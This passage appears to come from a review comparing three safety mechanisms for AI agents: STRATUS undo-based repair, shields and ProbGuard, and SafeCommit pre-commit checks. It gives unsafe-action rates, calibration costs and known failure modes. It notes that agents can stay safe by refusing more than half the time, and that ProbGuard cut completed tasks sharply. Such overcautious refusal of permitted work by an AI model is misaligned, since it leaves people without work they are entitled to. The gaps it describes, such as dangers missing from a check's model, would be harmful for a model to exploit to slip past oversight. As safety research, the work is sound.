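Most of the benefit comes from the checks, because without them the agent stays safe by refusing more than half the time. When the list of possible worlds omitted the true one in about 10% of cases, unsafe actions rose to 10.1%, and SafeCommit still refused nothing because it had not considered the real danger.

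The 5% applies to one decision. At the measured rate of 2.6%, an agent that makes 100 independent decisions has a 93% chance of at least one unsafe action. Using the union bound to keep the risk over all 100 decisions to at most 5% means setting α = 0.05% for each, which requires at least 1,999 past cases with known answers for calibration. The result of a check can also be out of date by the time the agent acts, as in the database tests of Zheng and colleagues.

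Akewar and Ranjan acknowledge that the worlds, safety labels and check results in their test were exact because their simulator produced them. They call the code a reference implementation and warn against using it to justify high-impact actions without separate validation and oversight. There is no evidence yet that a language model can list the relevant worlds in a real system.

### The three approaches compared

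How each approach handles adding the fifth worker depends on what someone wrote down beforehand. STRATUS would block the action if its developers had recorded that "remove" does not reverse it. A shield would block it if the model included the data layout, and SafeCommit would require a check if the old layout was destroyed in one of its worlds. If nobody had thought of the layout, all three would let the agent migrate.

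| | Making actions reversible | A small finite model | Checking before committing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption restored | A way back from mistakes | Known transitions and a short list of states | Enough knowledge of the current state to judge an action |
| Kind of guarantee | STRATUS: severity between repairs never exceeds its starting value, if the undo is exact. None for payments or messages already sent | Shields: no unsafe state, or a capped risk, in the model. ProbGuard: an accurate risk estimate, given enough runs | Each action is unsafe with probability at most α, or α + β if the list of worlds may be incomplete |
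| Evidence | 69.2% of 13 simulated repairs solved, against 15.4% with one attempt | Shields for models with billions of states. ProbGuard cut unsafe runs from 40.6% to 2.6%, and completed tasks from 59.4% to 10.4% | 2.6% unsafe actions on artificial problems, against 41.2% |
| Known failure | Outside effects, later work by others, and harm that the severity score does not measure | A fact missing from the model | A possibility missing from the list, and risk that adds up over many actions |
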